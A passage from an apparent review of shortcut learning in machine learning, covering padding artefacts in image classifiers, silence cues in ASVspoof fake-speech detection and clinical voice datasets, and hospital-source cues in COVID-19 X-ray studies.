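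The floor can also interfere with trimming. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trimmed the ends of recordings where the energy was more than 40 decibels below that of the loudest frame. In five real recordings from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures, even the loudest frame was below −60 decibels. The software could not register levels below −100 decibels, so nothing in these files counted as silence and they kept their full length.

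In *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Chettri and Sturm showed that they could exploit runs of zeros in audio to fool systems designed to detect replayed speech, meaning a recording of someone's voice played back to deceive a voice-recognition system. In their data, from the 2017 ASVspoof competition, genuine recordings began with frames of exact zeros and replayed ones did not, plausibly because playing a file through a loudspeaker and recording it again replaces the zeros with faint noise. Extra preprocessing reduced the problem. The systems modelled each class with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, so they were not neural networks. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020) returned to the same dataset in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, a case study of its artefacts.

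### Aeroplanes and copied sky

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that used padding in its decisions. The researchers had adapted a network trained on ImageNet to the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC photographs. The network accepted only square pictures, so they shrank each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels and filled the missing area by repeating the pixels at the edge. They then cut out squares of 227 by 227 pixels.

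For a photograph in the common 4:3 format, this adds 32 rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. The central square keeps about 35 of these 64 rows, so padding makes up roughly 15% of what the network receives. Each column of the padding repeats a single pixel, so trees or buildings at the edge of the photograph produce a band of coloured streaks, while clear sky produces a smooth blue band.

Photographs of flying aeroplanes often have sky at both the top and the bottom, so smooth blue bands were typical of this class in the training data. The researchers clustered heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each decision and found a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised largely by these bands. They had missed this group when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

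To test the explanation, they kept the network fixed and changed only how they made the test pictures square.

| Method | Content of the new edge | Average aeroplane score on aeroplane pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Copied edge pixels | Continues the edge without new detail | Baseline |
| Sky-blue padding | Uniform blue | Fell slightly |
| Cropping | The photograph's own central part | Fell more than with sky blue |
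| Mirroring | Repeats clouds and other detail | Fell |
| Padding in one random colour | Uniform, often the wrong colour | Fell much more than with sky blue |
| Random noise | Fine, irregular detail | Fell the most |

Noise borders alone would be weak evidence, because the network had never received them in training and unfamiliar input can lower any score. Pictures without aeroplanes provide stronger evidence. Sky-blue padding raised their aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. Unfamiliarity does not explain the increase. Padding also had a larger effect at the top and bottom of about 3,800 landscape pictures than at the sides of about 900 portrait ones. This matches the training photographs, where the sky usually reached the top and bottom edges.

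Sky was already a predictive part of the scene before the photographs were padded. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied an older type of classifier that received the photographs in their original shape, and it too used clear sky in the top half as evidence for aeroplanes. Copying the edge pixels extended the sky and removed its remaining detail, which probably made it easier to learn. Retraining the network on mirrored borders would have shown how much the padding added.

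Most of the network's evidence for aeroplanes came from the aeroplanes themselves, not the border. The experiment measured changes in score, not the number of pictures that changed class. The researchers worried about false alarms in practice, because a camera pointed at an empty sky would produce the same smooth edges that the network associated with aeroplanes.

### How zero padding reveals position

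The zeros that convolutional networks add internally are harder to notice because they never appear in the prepared pictures. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so its output should depend on a patch's contents, not its position. Near the edge, however, the filter also covers some of the added zeros.

For example, a network might take a row of pixels that all have the value 1. Each layer replaces every value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting the missing neighbour at the end of the row as zero.

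| Layer | End of the row | Second position | Third position | Fourth position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1 |

Every position in the row started with the same value, but after three layers the first four positions all have different values. Trained filters are more complicated than averages, but the influence of the zeros still moves inward one position per layer, and faster in networks that shrink the picture as they process it.

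Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured the position information in two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze the networks and trained a single small added layer to turn their features into the same image for every photograph, a gradient that changes steadily from one side to the other. The layer could succeed only if the features indicated position. They scored it by the rank correlation between its output and the true gradient, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

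The added layer scored 0.012 when given the photographs directly, 0.742 when given the features of VGG16, and 0.933 when given those of ResNet-152. With ResNet-152, it scored 0.987 even on a completely black picture, so the information cannot have come from the picture's content. In VGG16, the score rose from 0.101 with the first block of layers to 0.657 with the fifth, as one would expect if the information spreads inward from the border.

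When the researchers removed the zero padding from VGG16 without retraining it, the score fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Part of the fall may reflect disturbed features, and the experiment does not identify the source of the remaining 0.381. Adding zeros to the small layer itself, without a trained network, provides cleaner evidence. One ring of zeros raised the layer's score from 0.012 to 0.274, and two rings raised it to 0.397.

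Islam and colleagues also trained VGG16 from scratch with and without padding on tasks where position matters. In segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the standard overlap score was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. They attribute the difference to the position information that padding provides. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation. Without padding, a 3-by-3 filter covers a central pixel nine times but a corner pixel once, and this imbalance multiplies from layer to layer. Large outer parts of the picture then contribute very little, which would lower accuracy even if position were irrelevant.

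*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, again found that zero padding leads networks to encode position, and concluded that this can help or hurt depending on the task. It hurts when position predicts the label only because of how people prepared the data, for example by cropping every picture around the object. Zero padding can supply location information that convolution itself lacks, so a network that uses it may be able to tell Geirhos and colleagues' stars from their moons by location, although they wrote that a convolutional network could not.

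### Blind spots and uneven borders

Alsallakh and colleagues began studying padding after a traffic-light detector found a small light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next. The light was clearly visible in both frames, and the main difference was a small vertical shift as the car moved.

The detector was given an entirely blank picture, so any pattern in its features had to come from the network. The first layer's output was uniform but not zero, because each layer adds a learned constant. The zeros padded around that output therefore created an edge in the second layer's input. Over later layers, this edge thickened into lines that moved inward. Near the top of the picture, the lines pushed the detector towards predicting "background". A visible traffic light there received a score of 7%, and moving the picture up or down made the light detectable again.

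Replacing the zero padding with mirrored values and retraining the detector raised average precision from 49.58% to 57% when a detection had to overlap the true position by half, and from 3.7% to 8.44% when it had to overlap by three-quarters. Because the detector was retrained, unfamiliar features cannot explain the difference. The zero padding damaged the intended features, but it was not a shortcut because it predicted no label.

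The lines differed from side to side because of the size of the pictures. Networks shrink their input with filters that move two pixels at a time. A picture 224 pixels wide becomes 226 wide when one zero is added at each end. A filter three pixels wide starts at the left zero, and its last position ends just before the right zero. The filter therefore covers the zeros on the left but not those on the right, and likewise those at the top but not those at the bottom. In common networks this happens at all five shrinking steps, because 224 can be halved evenly five times.

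A width of 225 avoids this. With the two zeros it becomes 227, and the last position of the filter ends on the right zero. For networks with five such steps, the width and height must each be a multiple of 32, plus 1. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five ImageNet classifiers at 225 pixels, adding the extra row and column as constant padding on randomly chosen sides. All five improved, by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points. These gains are small, and the larger input also gives the final layer a grid of 8 by 8 positions instead of 7 by 7, which may account for some of the improvement.

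Zero padding remains the usual choice partly because training and inference can be up to 50% faster than with other methods. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) reports that networks with constant padding also score better when the training and test data come from the same source. The paper describes individual units that respond to the padding and argues that most networks trained with constant padding probably contain some. If so, relying on the padding would raise a network's score on an ordinary test set, for the same reason that a random split fails to expose other artefacts.

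### How padding changes the rest of a recording

In audio, padding can affect even those features that lie far from it. The cause is normalisation inside the network, a step that keeps values in a convenient range. For each channel, meaning the output of one filter over time, the network subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

y = (x − mean) / standard deviation.

WavLM Base, a speech model that many fake-speech detectors build on, uses group normalisation in its first layer. Elabid and Arar point out that each of the layer's 512 channels forms its own group, so the layer computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over the whole length of the input, including the padded zeros.

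If zero-padding doubles the length of a channel with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the mean and the sum of the squared values stay the same. There are twice as many values, so the variance halves and the standard deviation falls to s/√2. Dividing by this smaller number makes every real value about 1.41 times as large as it would have been without padding. In general, if real sound fills a fraction r of the input, the factor is 1/√r, so it is 2 for a recording that fills a quarter of the input.

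If the mean is not 0, the padding also shifts the values. When the mean equals the standard deviation and padding again doubles the length, the real values grow by a factor of only 1.15, but their average moves from 0 to 0.58. The effect therefore differs between channels, and turning the volume down afterwards would not reverse it.

Elabid and Arar measured the total effect of padding on 500 random training recordings from the 2019 ASVspoof dataset. They extracted features from each recording at its own length, then again after padding it to four seconds, and divided the average difference by the average size of the unpadded features. They also repeated the extraction with an attention mask, which stops the later layers from using padded positions.

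| Recordings | Median padding | Deviation at layer 4 | Deviation with attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 0.85 s | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Trimmed | 1.76 s | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The mask removed about half of the deviation in untrimmed recordings and less than a quarter in trimmed ones. The mask can't remove all of the deviation because it takes effect only after the first layers have normalised the real sound together with the zeros. The deviation grew with the amount of padding. In trimmed recordings without a mask, it was about 0.20 for less than one second of padding and about 0.94 for more than three seconds.

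Trimming makes this problem worse, because shorter recordings need more padding. Removing silence to eliminate one edge cue can therefore distort the features more. When software pads a group of recordings to the length of the longest, each recording's features also depend on which others are in its group.

Even a large distortion may not be a shortcut. Elabid and Arar trained a baseline on the amount of padding alone, and its EER was between 41.6% and 48.9% across their datasets, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The silence-only network of Müller and colleagues had reached 15.1%. Real and fake recordings evidently needed similar amounts of padding, so the feature was, in Hermann and colleagues' terms, available but barely predictive of the label.

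Avoiding padding did not reliably improve the detectors. The padded version had the lower equal error rate (EER) in three of four comparisons, by 0.02 to 1.12 percentage points, and the unpadded version had the lower EER in the fourth, by 0.66 points. Elabid and Arar still recommend extracting features without padding, because a recording's features then depend only on that recording. They tested only WavLM Base, and models with another kind of normalisation may behave differently.

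The near-chance result is also specific to these datasets. If the fakes in another collection were consistently shorter, the amount of padding would predict the label. Group normalisation would carry that information into the features of the speech itself, so deleting the padded frames afterwards would not remove it.

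## 2017 to 2026: silence at the ends of speech recordings

Most research on detecting fake speech relies on data from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that began in 2015. The name refers to automatic speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by voice, and spoofing, which means attempting to fool that check. The organisers give every team the same labelled recordings for training, then rank the teams by their errors on further recordings whose labels are withheld.

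An attacker can replay a recording of the real person, use text-to-speech software to generate a voice from written text, or use voice conversion to make a recording of one speaker resemble another. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the competition covered synthetic and converted speech in 2015, replay in 2017, and all three in 2019, with replay as a separate task. The 2019 data came from VCTK, a collection of English speech by many speakers. According to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), VCTK was recorded in a chamber that absorbs most echoes.

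### Trailing zeros in replayed speech

Chettri and Sturm had already found that zeros at the start of genuine recordings in the 2017 replay data helped give them away as genuine. *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (2018) reports that teams submitted 49 systems to the 2017 competition that used this data. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) found a similar flaw in the 2019 replay data, this time at the end of the fake recordings.

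The researchers had trained the same convolutional network twice, once on the first four seconds of each recording and once on the last four. On the development set, which competitors use to tune their systems, the equal error rate (EER) was 10.77% for the first four seconds and 5.98% for the last four. A loudspeaker distorts a whole sentence, so there was no obvious reason for the end to reveal more. The researchers examined recordings that the second network had classified with high confidence and found that the replayed ones tended to end in longer runs of zeros than the genuine ones.

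The organisers simulated the 2019 replay attacks instead of playing recordings in real rooms. The simulation may have produced the zeros, but Chettri and colleagues do not establish the cause.

To measure how much the detectors depended on the zeros, the researchers deleted the zeros from the training recordings, the test recordings or both. They did this for the network and for two Gaussian mixture models based on the competition's baselines. The mixture models score each short frame separately and average the scores.

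| Trailing zeros deleted from | Network, last 4 seconds | Mixture model 1 | Mixture model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 5.98% | 9.18% | 10.06% |
| Test recordings only | 19.80% | 13.27% | 15.59% |
| Training recordings only | 11.20% | 54.76% | 57.98% |
| Both sets | 12.85% | 41.09% | 58.71% |

Deleting the zeros only from the test recordings more than tripled the network's error. Part of that increase may come from the mismatch between training and test data, so the last row is a better measure of how much the zeros helped the network. The error in that row was about twice the original. The network could evidently detect replay without the zeros, though less well than one would expect from its competition score.

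The mixture models' results are harder to explain. Chettri and colleagues suggest that genuine and replayed speech are very similar under these models once the silence is removed. But mixture models trained with the zeros left in separated the same trimmed test recordings with errors of only 13% to 16%. The remaining speech must therefore have contained usable differences, and it isn't clear why models trained on trimmed speech didn't learn them.

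The script removed only exact zeros, so it left nearly silent stretches and the pauses between words. Removing silence from the start had much less effect. The competition's final test recordings also had trailing zeros, so Chettri and colleagues concluded that the scores on the replay task were too good and reported the problem to the organisers.

### Synthetic speech that starts almost at once

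In the task with synthetic and converted speech, the pattern was reversed, with genuine recordings having more silence at their ends than most fakes. The silence-only network of Müller and colleagues used this difference. Elabid and Arar later measured the silence using a threshold 40 decibels below the loudest frame. In the 2019 evaluation set, the median silence before the first sound was 0.77 seconds in genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds in fakes.

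The design of a speech synthesiser, as well as the trimming of its training material, helps explain why synthetic speech has little silence at its ends. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, describe three usual stages, in which the synthesiser turns the text into speech sounds or linguistic features, predicts how these should sound, and generates the waveform. Nothing in the text would lead any stage to add silence before the first word or after the last. A person recording a sentence, by contrast, leaves some silence before and after it, and also pauses to breathe.

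Müller and colleagues tested whether full detectors, which receive the sound itself, also used the silence. They trained a residual network, a convolutional network with a recurrent part, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a recording step by step. Each received either the whole recording or a random 2.4-second excerpt, with the silence at the ends kept or removed. A random excerpt may begin in the middle of a word, so its opening silence no longer shows how long the original silence was.

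| Silence at the ends | Part of the recording | Residual network | Convolutional and recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Whole | 5.87% | 7.48% | 8.33% |
| Kept | Random 2.4 seconds | 24.68% | 20.02% | 19.05% |
| Trimmed | Whole | 27.23% | 26.27% | 27.28% |
| Trimmed | Random 2.4 seconds | 29.13% | 25.47% | 25.62% |

Only the detectors in the first row had reliable access to the length of the silence. All the others did worse than the small network that received only that length, which had an EER of 15.1%. The excerpts also removed some of the speech, which could itself raise the error. However, shortening the recordings made little difference once the silence was gone, so the loss of speech probably explains little of the increase.

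In another experiment, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on unmodified recordings and trimmed only the test data. Its error rose from 7.35% to 35.32%, a larger increase than retraining on trimmed recordings produced. The training data had included fakes without silence but not genuine recordings without it, so the LSTM would tend to mistake trimmed genuine recordings for fakes.

RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 competition, works directly on the waveform. Trimming its training data raised its error on the 2019 evaluation set from 3.61% to 15.50%. On the 2021 data, the error rose from 10.38% to 27.39% for speech sent over telephone lines and from 6.28% to 20.79% for compressed speech of the kind found online. Elabid and Arar point out that Müller and colleagues don't make clear whether they also trimmed the test recordings, so it is uncertain how much of the increase comes from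 a mismatch between training and test data.

RawNet2 also receives excerpts, but they are four seconds long. The median recording in Elabid and Arar's sample of the 2019 training data lasted a little over three seconds. A four-second window therefore usually contains the whole recording, including the silence at both ends, while a 2.4-second window does not.

Müller and colleagues then gave their three detectors the length of the silence as an extra input, without trimming the recordings. This did not reduce the detectors' errors. Such a strong cue should have helped if the detectors had not been using it, so the result supports the view that they already were.

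The development set contains the same six kinds of fake as the training set, whereas 11 of the 13 kinds in the evaluation set are new. Even with trimmed recordings and random excerpts, the residual network had an error of only 1.83% on the development set, against 29.13% on the evaluation set. So the detectors had learned something about the speech itself, but it applied mainly to synthesisers in the training set. Silence was an especially useful cue because it also worked for most of the new synthesisers.

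The trimming probably left some of the cue. Elabid and Arar used the same 40-decibel threshold and then trained a classifier on the small amounts of silence that remained. Its error was between 31.55% and 35.58%, depending on how they measured the silence, which is still much lower than guessing would give. Some silence remained partly because a brief sound before a pause can stop the trimming, so the software keeps the pause. A stricter threshold removes more silence but may also remove quiet speech. With a threshold of 15 decibels, the software cut a median of 54% from the genuine recordings.

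### Why the cue works for some fakes and not for others

Müller and colleagues' silence-only network had an error of 15.1% on the evaluation set but 31.1% on the development set, although silence should indicate the same thing in both. They attribute the gap to the evaluation set having more attacks with telltale silences. Zhang and colleagues refined this explanation by separating text-to-speech from voice conversion.

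They used the share of a recording that is silent, because longer recordings naturally contain more silence. Software marked each frame of 10 milliseconds as speech or silence, and they calculated

P = number of silent frames / total number of frames.

Unlike the measurements above, P includes the pauses between words. It averaged about 0.4 for genuine speech and was much lower for most text-to-speech systems. Values for voice conversion were similar to those for genuine speech, because voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps the pauses.

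Zhang and colleagues then used P alone to classify each kind of fake in the evaluation set. The error was below 8% for all ten text-to-speech systems and as low as 0.2% for two of them. For the three voice-conversion systems it was 46% to 47%, barely better than guessing.

A simple calculation shows how these two groups produce the overall error. Suppose a share f of the fakes has pauses exactly like those of genuine speech, and the other fakes have so little silence that any reasonable threshold catches them. A threshold that wrongly rejects a share e of genuine recordings also rejects a share e of the fakes with natural pauses. It therefore accepts f(1 − e) of all the fakes. At the EER the two kinds of error are equally frequent, so

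e = f(1 − e), which gives e = f / (1 + f).

In the evaluation set, 3 of the 13 kinds of fake come from voice conversion, so f = 3/13 and e = 3/16, or 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues measured 18.2%. In the development set, three of the six kinds have natural pauses, two from voice conversion and one from an unusual text-to-speech system. That gives f = 1/2 and e = 33.3%, and they measured 31.7%. The cue therefore identified most text-to-speech almost perfectly and was nearly useless for the other fakes, so the overall error depended mainly on the proportion of each.

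The same division appeared when Zhang and colleagues removed all silence, including pauses between words, and retrained AASIST, a detector that works on the raw waveform. Its error rose from 1.24% to 45.6% on speech from the text-to-speech system A10, but only from 4.56% to 4.78% on speech from the voice-conversion system A18.

Elabid and Arar also found that trimming affected A10 the most, although they trimmed only the ends and used a different detector. The detector's error on A10 rose by 16.7 to 24.3 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A10 uses Tacotron 2, which produces high-quality speech without silence at the beginning or end. A detector that relied on silence would therefore have seemed good at detecting one of the more convincing voices in the collection.

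### A flaw in the data or a trace of synthesis?

Müller and colleagues treat the duration of the silence as an accident of data preparation, but they accept its sound as a legitimate clue because it results from synthesis. One can object that the same argument applies to duration. If synthetic speech usually starts without a pause, the missing pause also results from synthesis, and a detector can legitimately use it.

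Tacotron 2 provides evidence for their view of duration. Zhang and colleagues also examined FAD, another collection of fake speech, in which the output of a system based on Tacotron 2 contained a similar share of silence to genuine speech. The same kind of synthesiser can therefore produce recordings with or without the cue, depending on how someone implements it and collects its output. But three text-to-speech systems in the 2015 ASVspoof data and a second system in FAD had unusually little silence, so the pattern isn't limited to one competition.

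Zhang and colleagues separated the two properties by masking. In one version of the recordings, they replaced the silence with zeros, which preserved the position and length of every pause but removed its sound. In another, they masked the speech and left only the pauses. They compared these versions with recordings that had the silence cut out. Besides AASIST, they used SENet, a convolutional network that takes spectrograms as input, and LCNN, a smaller convolutional network that takes a compact summary of the spectrum.

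| What the detector received | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed recording | 1.14% | 6.76% | 1.59% |
| Speech, with the pauses replaced by zeros | 3.44% | 4.66% | 2.50% |
| Pauses only, with the speech masked | 6.24% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Speech only, with the pauses cut out | 20.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |

The versions in the second and fourth rows both lack the sound of the pauses, but only the second preserves their timing. Preserving the timing lowered the error by 17 to 22 percentage points. Keeping the sound as well, as in the first row, lowered it by about 2 more points for SENet and 1 for AASIST, but raised it for LCNN. This suggests that the detectors benefited mainly from the timing, which is the accidental property.

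Cutting out every pause also joins sounds that a pause had separated, which may have hidden real differences between genuine and fake speech. The 17 to 22 points are therefore probably an upper estimate. The result also depends on how finely the software cuts. When Zhang and colleagues marked silence in frames of 30 milliseconds instead of 10, more silence remained and SENet's error fell from 20.1% to 8.7%.

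For detecting voice conversion, the sound of the pauses mattered more than their total length, which doesn't help. SENet detected A18 from the pauses alone with an error of 6.2%, and A19 with an error of 12.8%, although A19 converts only the frames that contain speech and leaves the others unchanged. In the spectrograms of such recordings, Zhang and colleagues noticed faint vertical bands that look like impulse noise. A detector may have used these bands, which resemble the marks that abrupt cuts leave. But LCNN could hardly detect any of the three conversion systems from their pauses.

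They also attacked the detectors by adding silence to both ends of the fakes, which an attacker could do in seconds. They did not change the genuine recordings.

| Attached to the fakes | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14% | 6.76% | 1.59% |
| Silence from genuine recordings | 23.05% | 25.37% | 15.88% |
| Silence from other fakes | 2.65% | 5.14% | 10.13% |
| White noise at a similar level | 2.90% | 9.30% | 12.59% |

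SENet was fooled mainly by genuine silence. Any quiet addition would have fooled it if it had relied only on the length of the silence, so it must also have been sensitive to the sound. AASIST was vulnerable to all three additions. Masking the sound had little effect because the timing was still available to compensate, but the sound becomes important when an attacker makes the timing uninformative.

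Whether the sound is legitimate evidence depends on where it comes from. Breathing noises that a synthesiser can't imitate are a real sign of whether speech is synthetic, but the hiss of one recording chamber isn't, and a detector trained on a single source may confuse the two. When Zhang and colleagues trained SENet on the 2019 data and tested it on the 2015 evaluation data, its error was 45.09%. Replacing the pauses with zeros in both datasets reduced the error to 13.15%. Much of what SENet had learned from the pauses in the 2019 data therefore did not apply to the 2015 data, and it kept SENet from making good use of the speech. AASIST did not have this problem, as its error was 1.99% with the original pauses and 2.02% with zeros.

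Müller and colleagues' distinction therefore holds up well for the duration of silence, but they too readily treat its sound as a legitimate cue. Silence at the ends of a recording is a shortcut when it reveals only how someone cut the file, and its sound can also be a shortcut if it identifies the source of the recordings.

### Hidden tests without silence

The ASVspoof organisers tested for this in the 2021 competition. According to Liu and colleagues' overview, 54 teams submitted results, and each task's data included hidden subsets alongside the official test recordings. In some of these subsets, software had removed the intervals without speech. Elabid and Arar report that the top-ranked systems did worse on those subsets, and that the decline was larger for text-to-speech than for voice conversion, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

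The rules made this outcome likely, because the organisers released no new training data for 2021 and teams had to train their synthetic-speech detectors on the 2019 recordings, where silence was a strong cue. The telephone task also used the same speakers and the same 13 kinds of fake speech as the 2019 evaluation set, so silence remained useful in the official ranking. Müller and colleagues' silence-only network had an error of 19.93% on the telephone task and 17.42% on the task with compressed speech.

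When Zhang and colleagues removed silence only from the 2021 test data, the error of their AASIST detector rose from 7.52% to 28.66% on the telephone task and from 16.92% to 31.20% on the compressed speech. Retraining the detector on recordings without silence lowered these errors only slightly, to 27.66% and 27.88%. The lack of such recordings in the original training data therefore explains little of the increase.

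### A collection where the cue reverses

In-the-Wild, the collection of clips of public figures, has the opposite pattern of silence from the 2019 data. Elabid and Arar found a median leading silence of 0.00 seconds in its genuine clips and 0.24 seconds in its fakes. A likely reason is that the genuine clips are excerpts from longer interviews and speeches, so many begin when the person is already speaking. Elabid and Arar do not test this.

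They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the 2019 data using only the silence at the beginning and end of each recording, then tested it on both collections.

| Definition of silence | 2019 evaluation set | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| 30 decibels below the loudest frame | 18.82% | 49.20% |
| 40 decibels below the loudest frame | 23.40% | 58.39% |

An error of 58.39% is worse than guessing. The classifier had learned that long silences indicate genuine speech, but in the In-the-Wild collection they more often indicate fakes. Reversing all its predictions would have lowered the error to about 42%, so silence weakly predicts the label there too.

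Elabid and Arar compared detectors trained and tested on recordings with silence to detectors trained and tested on recordings without it. Trimming the silence raised the error on the 2019 evaluation set by 3.7 to 7.2 percentage points, but lowered it on new data, the In-the-Wild set, by 2.0 to 4.4 points. If the length of the silence were a reliable sign of synthetic speech, detectors that used it should have done better on the new data too. The improvement is less certain than the loss, because In-the-Wild has only 54 speakers in each class and the improvement exceeded the uncertainty from the choice of speakers in only three of the six configurations.

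According to *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the newest edition of the competition takes its genuine speech from MLS English, which has more than 4,000 speakers recorded outside studios, instead of VCTK, which has roughly 100 speakers. The fakes come from newer and stronger synthesisers as well as some older ones. The greater variety of rooms and microphones should make it harder for a detector to identify genuine speech by the sound of one chamber. The length of the silences may still differ between genuine and fake recordings, because it also depends on how people cut the genuine recordings and what each synthesiser adds at the ends. Training a silence-only classifier like the one above would be a quick way to check for this difference.

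### Diagnoses from the gaps between words

Medical researchers train similar networks to detect illness from a person's voice, and in some of their datasets silence is also a cue to the diagnosis. This silence is usually spread throughout the recording, and the cue often comes from the recording conditions rather than later processing, but researchers can find it with the same tests.

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In its recordings, patients and healthy people of similar age describe a drawing of a kitchen scene to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu, Feng and colleagues became suspicious when their network was right 97.2% of the time on these recordings. It was right only 81% of the time on a Mandarin collection with the same task.

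They first trained the network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. 83.1% of the time, it correctly identified whether the interviewer was talking to a patient, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin data. An interviewer might speak differently to a patient, so this result alone was not conclusive.

They then used the time stamps in the transcripts to extract the parts in which nobody spoke, joined them together and trained the network on up to 35 seconds of this silence. The network was right 98.9% of the time, more often than with the full recordings. They also tested the silent parts of three other collections. Two of them, ADReSS and ADReSSo, consist of Pitt recordings that the organisers of two competitions had cleaned of noise and adjusted to a similar volume.

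| Collection | Whole recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the result to background noise and other differences between the recording environments. To test this, they reduced the steady noise in the original Pitt recordings, evened out the volume and retrained the network. Its accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1%. About 63% of the selected participants were patients. If the silent recordings had the same proportion, a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would have done about as well. The cleaning did not change the length of the silence, so length can't explain the network's original accuracy.

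Accuracy on the whole Pitt recordings fell to 82%, close to the figures for the other collections, while accuracy on the Mandarin recordings hardly changed. This suggests that the cleaning removed little useful information about speech. These results also cast doubt on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study that reported 94.2% accuracy on the original Pitt recordings, whereas four studies that used only the audio from the cleaned competition data reported between 72.9% and 79.2%.

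In the Pitt corpus, the sound of the silence was the accidental cue, while the length of a pause could be a real symptom, since a person with dementia may need longer to find a word. Trimming pauses from such recordings could remove evidence that a doctor would want to keep. This is almost the reverse of fake speech, where the length of the silence was the accidental cue and its sound was sometimes legitimate evidence.

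Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other clinical collections. They trained the same kind of classifier on full recordings, on the first second alone, and on the intervals without speech, before and after noise reduction. They scored it by weighted F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. One collection, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to identify where each recording was made instead. The scores below use features from wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained without labels.

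| Collection | Task | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

TORGO gives the clearest sign of a shortcut. The classifier did slightly better on silence than on speech, and noise reduction removed much of the advantage. With another set of features, the most influential ones described loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. After Jouaiti and Ma evened out the loudness, the score for silence was still 0.92, so loudness was not the only cue. However, TORGO has only 15 speakers, and Jouaiti and Ma reserved about a fifth of them for testing,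 so misclassifying one of those three people can change the score a great deal.

For depression, silence may have scored as well as speech because neither contained much that the classifier could use. About 76% of the participants in that collection are not depressed, so a program that labelled everyone healthy would have a weighted F1 score of about 0.66. The classifier did only a little better than that with the full recordings.

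The two Parkinson's collections gave weaker evidence of a shortcut. With these features, the full recordings worked better than silence in both. Neurovoz's creators report that they recorded everyone in the same environment with the same equipment, which should have prevented the kind of difference found in the Pitt corpus. Yet with two other sets of features, silence did almost as well as speech on Neurovoz (0.71 against 0.72, and 0.68 against 0.69). Noise reduction lowered the silence scores to 0.54 and 0.48, so the background sound still seems to have carried some information about the diagnosis.

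## 2018 to 2026: borders, markers and masking in medical images

In the Pitt corpus, background noise from the place of recording revealed the diagnosis. In medical images, traces of the hospital that produced them can do the same. Training a network takes many images of both sick and healthy people, and one hospital seldom has enough for a new or rare disease, so researchers merge collections from several sources. These sources differ in their machines, their image-processing software and how they crop, label and save files. Sometimes all the sick patients come from one source and all the healthy people from another, and then anything that identifies the source also predicts the diagnosis.

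Networks easily identify an image's source. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) cites 2018 work by Zech and colleagues as evidence that networks can tell chest X-rays from different hospitals apart. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on datasets in which images with different diagnoses came almost entirely from different sources.

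### Chest X-rays in the pandemic

In early 2020, most studies took their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public repository of images uploaded by doctors around the world, and their healthy X-rays from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe a study by Narin and colleagues that combined 50 images from this repository with 50 healthy ones from the website Kaggle and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle collection contains only X-rays of children, so a network could have scored well by distinguishing children from adults.

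Maguolo and Nanni tested how much a network could learn from such datasets with the lungs hidden. They combined 144 pictures from the COVID-19 repository with the Kaggle collection and two much larger ones, NIH and CheXpert. They shrank each picture until its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then blacked out a square of up to 300 by 300 pixels in the middle, which covered most of the lungs. Then they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which collection each picture came from.

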